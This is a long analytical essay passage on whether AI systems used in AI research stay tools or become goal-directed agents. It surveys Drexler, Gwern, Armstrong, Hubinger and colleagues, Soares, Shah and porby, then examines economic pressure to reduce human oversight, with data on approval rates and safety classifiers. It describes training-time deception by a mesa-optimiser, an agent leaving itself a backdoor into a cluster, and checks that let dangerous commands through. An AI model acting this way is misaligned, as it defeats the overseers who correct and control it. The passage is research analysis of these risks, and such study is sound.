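Karnofsky and his critics mostly had a single very capable program in mind. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started instead from how people develop AI systems and what they use them for, and called his model comprehensive AI services. A service performs some kind of task for its users. His standard example is translation. A superintelligent translator could catch every pun and nuance without having any other goal, including the goal of becoming a better translator.

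AI research consists of tasks that developers can automate one by one. As they do, AI systems speed up the development of other AI systems, including those used in development. A service that generates training examples might help to produce a better coding service, which then speeds up the programs that test both. The technology improves recursively without any system having to rewrite itself or aim at overall progress. Drexler considers this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, because any technique that would let an agent improve itself could speed up ordinary research first.

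The process might still produce an agent if somebody orders one, but the agent would be one kind of product among many and would have no special role in making the next product.

The model relies on separating development from use. Unlike people, an AI system does not have to learn as it works. A developer can train a translator, stop the training and release a fixed version, which may translate better than any human even though it cannot learn new words. Users' corrections can go into a later version, through a separate process with its own tests.

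Drexler lists the stages of development, from selecting a task to upgrading the finished system. Suppose a hospital orders a service that rewrites discharge letters in plain language.

1. *Selecting the task.* The hospital wants letters that patients can understand, with every dose and date unchanged. A development service helps to draw up the specification. It uses a model of what people approve and disapprove of to supply what nobody thought to mention, such as that the letters shouldn't leave out bad news.
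2. *Design and training.* Other services choose a suitable architecture, collect example letters and train the system on a fixed budget. Nobody at the hospital needs to take part.
3. *Testing.* Separate services hunt for errors. Doctors read a sample and decide what error rate is acceptable.
4. *Release.* Someone at the hospital approves the system. It receives letters and returns letters, and has no access to the machinery that trained it.
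5. *Feedback and upgrades.* Patients' complaints become data for the next version, which has to pass the tests again.

People choose a service's goal when they order it, set the standard when they test it, and decide whether to release it. They don't have to approve each training run, and Drexler thought they could be even less involved in basic AI research. Services could try out training methods faster than anyone could follow, while people guided and monitored the research without participating in it. Applications that act on the world would need closer attention.

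This part of the scheme bears most directly on goal selection, and it is less convincing than the hospital example. The hospital knows what a good letter looks like and the job has an end, whereas "find better training methods" is open-ended. Somebody has to divide it into bounded jobs and decide which to do first, and a service that divided it would be choosing research problems. People outside the loop could inspect and overrule its choices, but only when they had time to look.

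Drexler argued that capable systems will not necessarily seek to become more capable. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, including one limited in time and resources, for which extra power or intelligence would be useless. If the system's score also includes a penalty for the resources it uses, stronger optimisation makes it use fewer of them. With such a penalty, Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its finished paperclips would eventually stop. Suppose it begins with a 1% doubt about the number, each check halves the doubt, and the penalty for a check equals the value of removing 0.1 percentage points of doubt. The first three checks remove 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points. A fourth would remove only about 0.06, so the agent stops after three.

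Drexler did not expect the drive for resources to disappear. Services that attract users also attract money and processors, so competition can favour resource-hungry services even if none of them aims to acquire resources. He called such tendencies tropisms, the word biologists use for the way a plant grows towards light.

### Can assembled services compete?

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the report a mostly favourable *Book Review* (2019), but doubted that services could handle problems with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these, he argued, with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that such work might need broad knowledge and the ability to learn on the fly, but maintained that a system could have both without being an agent. A participant in the discussion under Rohin Shah's summary of the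 report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), similarly argued that there is little data for training a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be. A general reasoner might manage it, the participant added, but could also replace many of the separate services.

Alexander also worried that agents might be easier to produce than services if developers had to create broad understanding by letting systems compete in simulated worlds, as evolution produced ours. Language models eased this worry considerably, because they learned a great deal about the world by predicting text, with little or no experience of acting in it. But developers have since trained them on long tasks by reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Alexander had in mind.

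He also asked how far anyone can separate thinking from agency. Animals choose where to direct their attention, and people choose which book to read or which part of a problem to try first. Researchers make such choices constantly, so Drexler's model needs systems that make them. But these are mostly choices of intermediate steps, which require some goal-directedness during the task but not a goal that outlasts it.

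In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), Ngo (2019) considered Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. He agreed that AI services would surpass people in many areas before any single system surpassed them in all, but he expected the services to converge into something resembling a single goal-directed agent. Drexler might then be right about the first stage of AI development but wrong about the stage when AI becomes truly dangerous.

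Services without goals of their own could converge into something like a single agent. A company that uses forty services will want another one to coordinate them, and will save time by giving the coordinator a standing objective. Drexler replies that coordination doesn't turn many systems into one. Services that compete, check one another and work for different customers don't add up to an agent maximising a single quantity, any more than the firms in a city do. This is true of a market, but services that all work for the same coordinator inside one company are much more like a single agent.

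In the discussion under Shah's summary, one participant defended Drexler's forecast, arguing that it extended existing trends while each rival forecast needed something new. An early general agent, for example, would need one learning algorithm that worked for everything. The participant expected that if somebody found such an algorithm, somebody would build the agent, because it could bring economic benefits that services hadn't yet captured. Language models are the closest thing to such an algorithm so far, and companies have built agents from them.

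### Whether someone builds the agent anyway

Alexander thought that if an agent would be more effective than a collection of services, there would eventually be pressure to build it, and he said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler argued that AI systems are valuable for the services they provide, and that a set of task-focused systems could provide any service a general agent could. He also saw little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to machines, because such decisions are a small part of the work and people can make them without slowing the rest down much.

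This argument works best for customers who know what they want made or done. It is weaker for someone who just wants more money and would let an agent earn it however it could. Alexander's readers also referred him to the writer Gwern, who argues that tools are likely to turn into agents because agents outperform them.

By Alexander's account, Drexler assumed that someone would eventually build a dangerous agent, if only for fun. He hoped that highly capable services would exist by then, some to spot a rogue agent and others to plan and carry out a defence. The report also lists the danger that the same services could help people build such an agent. Drexler's argument therefore gives a reason to develop strong services before strong agents, but it gives little reassurance if the two arrive together.

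### After language models

In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract model still fitted, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could fit it to a role with some further training or even just a prompt. He admitted this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, though it did not quite refute it. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them, although he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable.

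He saw language models as evidence that intelligence can arise without goals. He also saw them as a new source of risk, because a model with no goals of its own can easily play a character that has goals, including one that proposes plans for conquering the world.

His prediction about recursive improvement has held up best. By 2023 people were already using language models to generate training data for other models and to give feedback during training. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic also fits the prediction, since it didn't come from a single agent rewriting its own code. Alexander took the report to mean that fully automating AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project" that few would choose. The report's abstract already anticipated more automation than that, and some of the largest AI companies now pursue full automation as a priority.

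Much of the work also has the bounded form that Drexler described. Anthropic's speed test, for example, would fit into his report without alteration.

Drexler was less accurate about the role of agents. In his abstract, he treats them as products and denies that they are a natural or necessary engine of progress. Yet a general model in a scaffold, editing files and running code for hours, has become the main tool of AI research. Drexler always allowed for agents that focus on a task, and most of these agents do work on tasks that people assign. But AI companies did not wait to assemble a comprehensive set of services before building agents.

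Drexler wanted the members of a team of agents to differ in knowledge and role. Some would compete to offer solutions and others to find flaws, with no memory of earlier rounds that might help them collude. Teams like the one in Anthropic's supervision project resemble this model superficially. At Anthropic, however, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. Copies of one model are likely to overlook some of the same mistakes, and if training had given the model an unwanted goal, the reviewer could easily share it. Drexler noted in 2023 that developers can make models differ through training and prompting, but they have to do so deliberately.

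General models have also removed a safeguard that narrow training provided with almost no extra effort. A translation system in 2019 could not do AI research, because its training covered only translation. The model behind a translation service today may also be able to write training code. Its instructions, its further training and the permissions its operator gives it keep it to translation, and a careless operator can quickly change any of these.

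## Why systems built as tools may become agents

Karnofsky's planner and Drexler's services keep goals out of AI research only while they remain tools, as intended. Several writers argue that they won't remain tools, for technical reasons that would apply even to a laboratory with no competitors or customers.

These arguments use "goal" to mean both completing a task and pursuing something further that the task serves. Suppose an agent has to fix a training run that keeps crashing. It tries one setting after another until the run works, then stops because its goal was only to fix the run. Another agent fixes the same run but also leaves itself a way back into the computing cluster, because fixing the run is a means to some further goal. A further goal like this could give a system a reason to shape its successors. An argument that research systems will pursue their tasks persistently may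 not show that they will pursue anything else.

### Choosing what to learn from

Karnofsky's tool works out the best action from a fixed set of data. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that relying on fixed data makes the tool less intelligent, as well as less useful, than a system that can act. The premise is that some data are much more informative than others. A classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns little from another dog photograph and a lot from another cat. A system that can choose what to look at next learns more from the same effort. Gwern concludes that such systems will do better even at tasks like classification, where the output is only an answer.

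For example, researchers might want to find the highest learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, at which a training run stays stable. Rates below some threshold work and rates above it ruin the run, but the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the researchers fix all their experiments in advance, the best they can do is space them evenly, and ten runs narrow the threshold to 1/11 of the range. If they choose each run after seeing the last, they can start at 0.5, go up to 0.75 if that works or down to 0.25 if it doesn't, and keep halving. Ten runs then narrow the threshold to 1/1,024 of the range, which would take 1,023 evenly spaced runs.

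For a precision of ε, the fixed plan needs about 1/ε runs and the halving plan about log₂(1/ε). Gwern cites the same contrast from Settles's 2010 work on active learning, in which a system picks its own training examples. Real experiments are noisier, and the savings are usually smaller. Adapting also takes time, because the halving plan has to wait for ten results in a row, while the fixed runs can all happen at once. But adapting just once still saves many runs. If the researchers do 31 runs, then 31 more inside the interval identified by the first batch, they get the same precision from 62 runs in two rounds.

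AI R&D involves many such choices, which Gwern goes through level by level. They include which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on next, how large each training step should be and how many layers the next network should have. Choosing experiments well speeds up drug discovery, and in AI research it may also produce a better system for choosing experiments.

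A system can sometimes learn almost nothing from a fixed dataset. A robot arm moving at random will probably never grip an object, so a record of a million random movements may contain no successes. An arm that acts on its best guess, measures how close it came and tries again can make progress. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that had never appeared in human games.

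All this counts heavily against a research tool that never touches an experiment. It counts much less against a tool without goals of its own, because Gwern's definition of "action" includes even the attention mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight. The halving plan is a few lines of code that end when the threshold is narrow enough, and a researcher could carry it out by hand. But Gwern's argument makes it hard to avoid Karnofsky's concession that people would sometimes skip their review, because even someone who can approve ten training runs can't approve every batch of examples in a run that chooses millions of them. Gwern concedes that systems that make so many choices are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

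### Why the best agent should be at least as good

Gwern adds what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents can always match tools. Call a rule for what to do in every situation a policy. Let T be the set of policies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and J(π) the performance of policy π. An agent can choose to do nothing except report answers, so every policy in T is also in A, and therefore

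max J(π) over A ≥ max J(π) over T

The mathematics is sound, since adding options can't lower a maximum, though it may not raise it. Gwern also makes the claim conditional on the agent having enough data to learn not to act where acting doesn't help, and looking far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

Training also has to find the maximum, which is harder in a larger set. If a task has ten steps with two options at each, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and a search that can try 1,000 of them covers nearly all. With four options at each step there are about a million, and the same search covers about a tenth of one percent. Training methods search far more efficiently than this, but extra options still require more searching, and a developer with a limited budget may get a better result from the smaller set.

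The other weak point is J, which may leave out damage that a system does. Suppose the best tool scores 80 and does no damage, while the highest-scoring agent gets 90 by taking processors from another project, a loss of 30 to the company. The agent scores higher on J, but the company would be better off with the tool, because the agent's net value is only 60. If the developers could include the damage in J, the inequality would hold for the corrected score, and the best agent would again be at least as good as the best tool. But people restrict a system's actions largely because they don't trust themselves to list every kind of damage in advance.

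Gwern's proof gives developers a reason to try agents wherever they care only about measured performance. The proof concerns which policies a system can carry out, and it would hold equally for an agent that shut down after every task.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

A tool might also recommend that people turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Good plans use resources well, and the AI is one of those resources. Armstrong therefore argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. A less direct plan might copy the tool's software into an agent, or have people consult the tool so often that they end up carrying out whatever it proposes.

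If a tool ranks plans by their results and considers plans in which it acts, it can recommend being given more autonomy even if it has no desire to be free. For example, if a researcher asks how to cut training costs by a fifth, the top answer may be to give the tool an account on the cluster and let it test changes for a month, and this could be good advice.

In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one participant objected that people can tell a tool to do something finite and stop. The participant argued that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create an agent with a lasting desire for paperclips, since that agent would never stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the plan. A route planner can shut down once it has displayed a route, and the driver will still be on the road an hour later. The limits therefore have to apply to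 the plan as well, for instance by excluding any plan that needs more than eight processors or runs past Friday. A tool that ranks only plans within these limits may still recommend an agent, but that agent's task would be bounded.

The pseudonymous alignment researcher porby (2023) answers a similar worry in an *FAQ* by pointing to how well language models understand requests. If someone asks for a really good recipe, a script that launches a powerful successor is a terrible answer, and a model that can work out what people leave unsaid is able to recognize that. This reply is convincing for recipes but less so for AI research, where "let me run the experiments myself" and "build a better research agent" are sensible suggestions. The danger there is that a person accepts a reasonable plan without noticing that it has no end date.

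### Search that nobody programmed

Armstrong's tool becomes an agent only if somebody follows its advice. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could produce a goal without anyone deciding that the system should have one.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks may likewise do no searching and instead rely on useful responses that training selected. But training might produce a network that does its own searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Programmers write the training objective but not the network's own, which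 is whatever happened to produce good scores.

Training might favour such a network because search adapts to new situations. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Training has a total amount P of optimisation to spend, measured in bits, and the network will face N situations that each need a different response. Training can tune the responses one by one, which divides its effort N ways. Or it can spend f(x) on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself, which helps in every situation. The best choice of x maximises

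(P − f(x))/N + x

Take P = 10,000 and suppose, purely for illustration, that f(x) = x².

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search is nearly worthless for a system that faces only one situation, but if the system faces a thousand, all of the optimization in training should go toward search. AI research is close to the second case because almost every bug and experiment differs from the last.

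Training may not produce a network that does its own search, though, because it improves the network in small steps and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none. A penalty on computing time also favours ready-made responses over search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that narrow tasks would make mesa-optimisers less likely, so many separate services might be safer than one general system. This argument favours the services Drexler originally proposed over today's, which run on general models.

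In 2019 this was theory, but researchers have since found search inside networks that nobody programmed to search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. The network had no built-in planner and no explicit model of the game, but a simple classifier could predict from its internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square. The researchers watched plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and saw the network replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. They could also steer the network's behaviour by altering a plan inside it.

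Chess provides similar evidence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a network from the Leela chess project represents future moves internally and uses them to choose its current move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) connects this kind of research to the worry about mesa-optimisers with their own objectives.

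The search that Hubinger and colleagues predicted therefore does occur, at least in networks that play games. None of these networks shows any sign of pursuing a goal that extends beyond the current puzzle or game.

A learned objective can still be wrong within a task. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it may very competently navigate to the nearest red object instead. A research agent trained only on benchmarks where a higher score meant a better model could similarly learn to pursue the score itself. Its objective would be wrong, but might still not extend beyond the task.

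Hubinger and colleagues argue that a longer-lasting goal also requires an objective that extends across changes to the network's own weights. They imagine a robot whose trainers want it to go to corner A, while its own objective is to reach corner B. It goes through two rounds of training and then three rounds of use. If it goes to B in the first round, its trainers correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A during training, it can go to B in all three later rounds. This deception serves the robot's objective only because that objective covers all five rounds. If the objective covered only the present round, the robot would go to B immediately, and its trainers would correct it.

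Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage such long-lasting objectives. They think it most plausible when an agent's actions have permanent effects from one training episode to the next, or when it has to plan across episodes. Puzzles usually start afresh, but effects usually carry over in research because code and notes from one project remain for the next, and the work may produce a new model. Developers who rewarded a system for progress over a long series of projects would therefore create a condition for long-lasting objectives that is missing in Sokoban.

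### Long tasks and persistence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues from the nature of the work. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The definition concerns only behaviour, and Soares makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI.

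Long tasks in the real world involve many surprises. A system that switched to a new target at every setback would rarely finish such tasks, so one that reliably finishes them must keep returning to its target. Soares considers this almost a tautology. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned their most ambitious targets within hours and then failed. Claude's search for the setting that crashed Anthropic's training jobs is a small example of a system that did keep returning to its target.

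According to a critical review under Soares's post, people worried about AI risk are relieved that a model doesn't pursue long-term goals, while people who want it to run a company see this as a defect to fix. As developers make progress on fixing it, the first group loses its reason for relief.

But the whole system can persist without its model having a goal. In a loop like Tallinn's, the scaffold and the model together keep pursuing a target, as Soares describes, but the target is a line of text that the operator can change or delete. Something must keep the target fixed during a long task, although it doesn't have to be in the model's weights or last after the task is over.

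Soares's second claim, for which he says he has even less argument, is that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. An AI that is good at overcoming obstacles might have similarly tangled goals, and would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Only this second claim concerns goals beyond the assigned task, since the first could be entirely true of a system that pursues exactly what its operator asked for.

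The review also lists ways to avoid this outcome. An AI might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and the desire for integrity might outweigh the other when they conflict. Developers might shape the desire to finish the task so that it never makes betrayal attractive. Or people might stay involved in decisions and not build fully autonomous systems at all.

### Does intelligence imply goals?

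An older argument was meant to derive goals from intelligence alone. Suppose a research system prefers dataset A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up an hour of processor time for each swap it prefers. If it starts with B, it swaps to A, then to C, then back to B, and ends where it began with three fewer hours. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent avoids sure losses like this only if it acts as though it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A very intelligent system would presumably not make losing trades that people could spot, so people should expect it to look like a utility maximiser and, according to the argument, to pursue some goal relentlessly.

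Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, blocks the last step with a simple construction. Take any system, let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

If a utility function U gives the full score to whatever a system does at every step, the system maximises U perfectly. By this standard, a program that prints a route and stops is a utility maximiser, and so is a robot that only twitches, so the standard doesn't distinguish agents from tools. Shah leaves open whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

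The construction works only because U can reward every action. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assigns value only to the final state of the world, and coherence then does restrict what a system can do. If earlier steps can carry any reward, every policy is again optimal for some set of values. So coherence restricts behavior only with the further premise that the system cares about how things turn out.

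Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure towards goals remains even if Shah's point removes the proof. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but treats its likely connection with goals as a separate question.

Developers can supply the missing premise through what they reward. If they reward a coding agent for writing a program that passes its tests, an agent that goes round in circles earns less reward, so training tends to remove that behavior. But developers usually reward finishing the task, so the repaired argument supports only consistent pursuit of the task. Shah's construction also does not refute Soares's first claim, because a robot that only twitches will never finish a long project, whatever utility function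 is assigned to it.

### Models with no goal by default

If coherence doesn't require goals in the outside world, developers might be able to build very capable systems without such goals. These systems, which porby calls "goal agnostic", have preferences about which output should follow which input, but no unconditional preferences about the world. A random sample of their behaviour has a negligible chance of coming from a dangerous optimiser. The main candidates are language models that have learned only to predict text. A model like this can continue the record of a chess game with strong moves, but it has no reason to steer a conversation about dinner towards chess.

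porby expects prediction to produce this property because stray goals lead to mistakes. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Any fondness for losing pieces that leaks into ordinary chess makes the predictions worse, and training corrects it. Add every other game, then conversations, programs and laboratory records, and hardly any preference about the world could help with all of them. Even a desire to predict well would cause trouble. A model with that desire might choose a slightly wrong word now to make later words easier to predict. Standard training penalises the wrong word at once and gives no credit for the later gain.

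The proposal doesn't prevent people from creating agents by having the model play a character with goals, as Drexler warned, or by putting it in a scaffold. porby accepts that gradual increases in agency are often useful, but thinks crude optimisers are too unreliable to be attractive. For example, if a simulated walker's only reward is for getting 100 metres from the start, it may find a bug that launches it sideways at seven times the speed of sound, which is useless to anyone who wants a walking robot. This argument holds for obvious failures, but a system that games its score in ways its developers don't notice will still look like an improvement.

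Reinforcement learning is a greater threat to the proposal. If a model is rewarded for its total number of correct predictions over a long episode, the trick with the slightly wrong word can increase its reward. In 2023, porby thought that the fine-tuning behind chatbots such as ChatGPT had probably changed the underlying predictor only a little, but singled out heavy training on rare and distant rewards as a danger. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long project is compatible with many goals. The model's goal might be to finish the project or to achieve something else that finishing it helps with, and the developers would see the same score in either case.

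## Economic pressure to merge the two

A company may let a research system choose what to work on, even if the system has no lasting goals of its own, because waiting for people to choose costs money. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that buyers would prefer agents to equally intelligent tools because they want results more than advice, just as drivers want directions only to reach their destination.

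Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, better software can at most double the program's speed. A rival with no overseer doesn't have this limit, so a firm may replace its overseer with an AI that is worse in many ways but much faster.

In chess contests that allowed computer help, players gave up control in stages. Grandmasters at first chose the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that programs suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including mistakes as trivial as a misclick.

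A trading firm that delegates trades to an AI system still chooses profit as the goal, and a chess player who consults an engine still chooses checkmate. Delegating research is different because much of the work is deciding what to try next. A company that wants to automate every slow step will eventually want to automate that decision too.

### How much people slow things down

Gwern's argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let h be the share of the original working time that people keep, and let AI do the rest s times as fast. If the project used to take one unit of time, the people's part still takes h and the AI's part takes (1 − h)/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

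speedup = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share left to people (h) | AI 5 times as fast | AI 50 times as fast | AI 500 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
| 2% | 4.6 | 25.3 | 45.5 |
| None | 5 | 50 | 500 |

The speedup can't exceed 1/h, so a company that leaves 20% of the work to people can't go more than five times as fast. If its AI is already 50 times as fast as people, making the AI another ten times faster raises the company's speed by only 7%. Cutting the people's share to 5% instead would triple the company's speed. Removing people entirely multiplies the speed by 1 + h(s − 1), so the incentive to remove them grows as the AI improves. With h at 5%, removing them makes the company 1.2 times as fast with the slowest AI in the table and 26 times as fast with the fastest.

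Goal selection is only part of the work people still do. Suppose that in a 100-hour project, people spend two hours choosing the problem and the measure of success, and 18 hours approving actions and reading output, while an AI does the rest. If the AI is 50 times as fast as people, handing over the 18 hours raises the speedup from 4.6 to about 25, and people still choose every problem. Handing over the last two hours doubles the speedup to 50. If the AI is 500 times as fast, keeping those two hours with people limits the speedup to about 45 instead of 500. The pressure to hand over goal selection therefore comes late, but it can be very strong.

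The formula doesn't account for errors. If only a fifth of the results are usable without people, the 50-fold speedup shrinks to 10-fold, which is less than the 14.5-fold speedup with people doing 5% of the work. Removing people helps only if at least 29% of the results are usable and the company can identify the unusable ones without extra work. Identifying them was probably part of the people's job.

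It also leaves out computing power. A training run takes the same time whoever started it. If 30% of a project's time goes on runs that nobody can shorten, cutting the people's share from 5% to nothing raises the speedup only from about 2.8 times to 3.2 times. Better thinking might reduce the number of runs a project needs, but nobody knows by how much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also helped to write, describes those findings as inconclusive.

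The formula doesn't allow for one person supervising many agents at once, but the ceiling is still 1/h when they do. If each project needs five hours of a person's attention where it once needed 100 hours of work, that person can handle 20 projects in the time one used to take. The extra output may also not be worth much. Technical workers told METR that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

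### How much users already hand over

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce at the company. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many of them now build tools to keep track of agents instead.

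Some users of coding agents have also stopped approving every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

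The median length of these turns was 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. In a separate sample of actions by customers' own agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model judged each action without seeing the rest of the session.

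Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer, users approved 97% of permission requests and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

Anthropic compared the classifier with people by hiring 1,053 testers and replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They may have been less careful than usual because their own projects weren't at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests make people careless but points out that auto mode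 still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, by having a second agent review risky actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions with this review stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In its example of 10,000 actions, 720 would previously have needed a person's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these, and only three of the other seven ended with a question to the user.

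None of this shows that users are giving up the choice of goals. In Anthropic's data, users who approve almost every command still reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts. They seem to care about the direction of the work but not much about the individual steps, which is roughly how people would behave if they wanted to keep choosing the goals themselves.

Data from outside the two companies are consistent with this. Nadi (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 sets of proposed code changes written by GitHub's Copilot agent and found that people did not intervene in 58% of them. When people did intervene, they typically went back and forth with the agent only twice. In SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from 18.3%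 in February to 52.6% in early September. Yet users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code turns that SALT-NLP analysed.

The evidence that AI agents cause careless code review is weak. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents.

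### Speed inside one company

A company can want faster research even without a rival. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that step-by-step oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Genewein and colleagues also expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks across the economy, and the pressure to automate those tasks to grow.

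Cunningham and colleagues, economists affiliated with the Elasticity Institute, ask how far this could go. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

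Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on a measure of capability derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

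Current gains appear smaller. Models improved by 16 points between February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as productively with AI, which works out to a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the gain from the next point. OpenAI, for example, said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says that two of its authors cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

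A rule about goals would affect the second term. Cunningham and colleagues warn that human labour could become a bottleneck if agents can do only some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste. A rule that only people may choose the problems could create the same bottleneck even after agents had acquired taste. Someone worried about runaway improvement might want the rule for that reason, but the company would lose speed, and would lose more with each better model.

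### Competition between companies and states

A company with no rivals could decide that keeping people involved was worth the lost speed, but competition makes that harder. If two companies have AI that works 50 times as fast as people, and one leaves 5% of the work to people while the other leaves none, the second moves more than three times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during an acceleration, even a small difference in technical skill between companies could become a large gap in capability and power. They raise the same concern about states. Both companies might prefer that everyone keep people involved, but neither wants to be the only one that does. This is one reason several heads of AI companies want a slowdown to be coordinated.

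Gwern gives the example of military drones. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and there were signs that the overseers were starting to approve decisions without properly checking them. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only after the weapons had acted. In cyber-defence, Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper and more available AI to lead both attackers and defenders to use much more of it.

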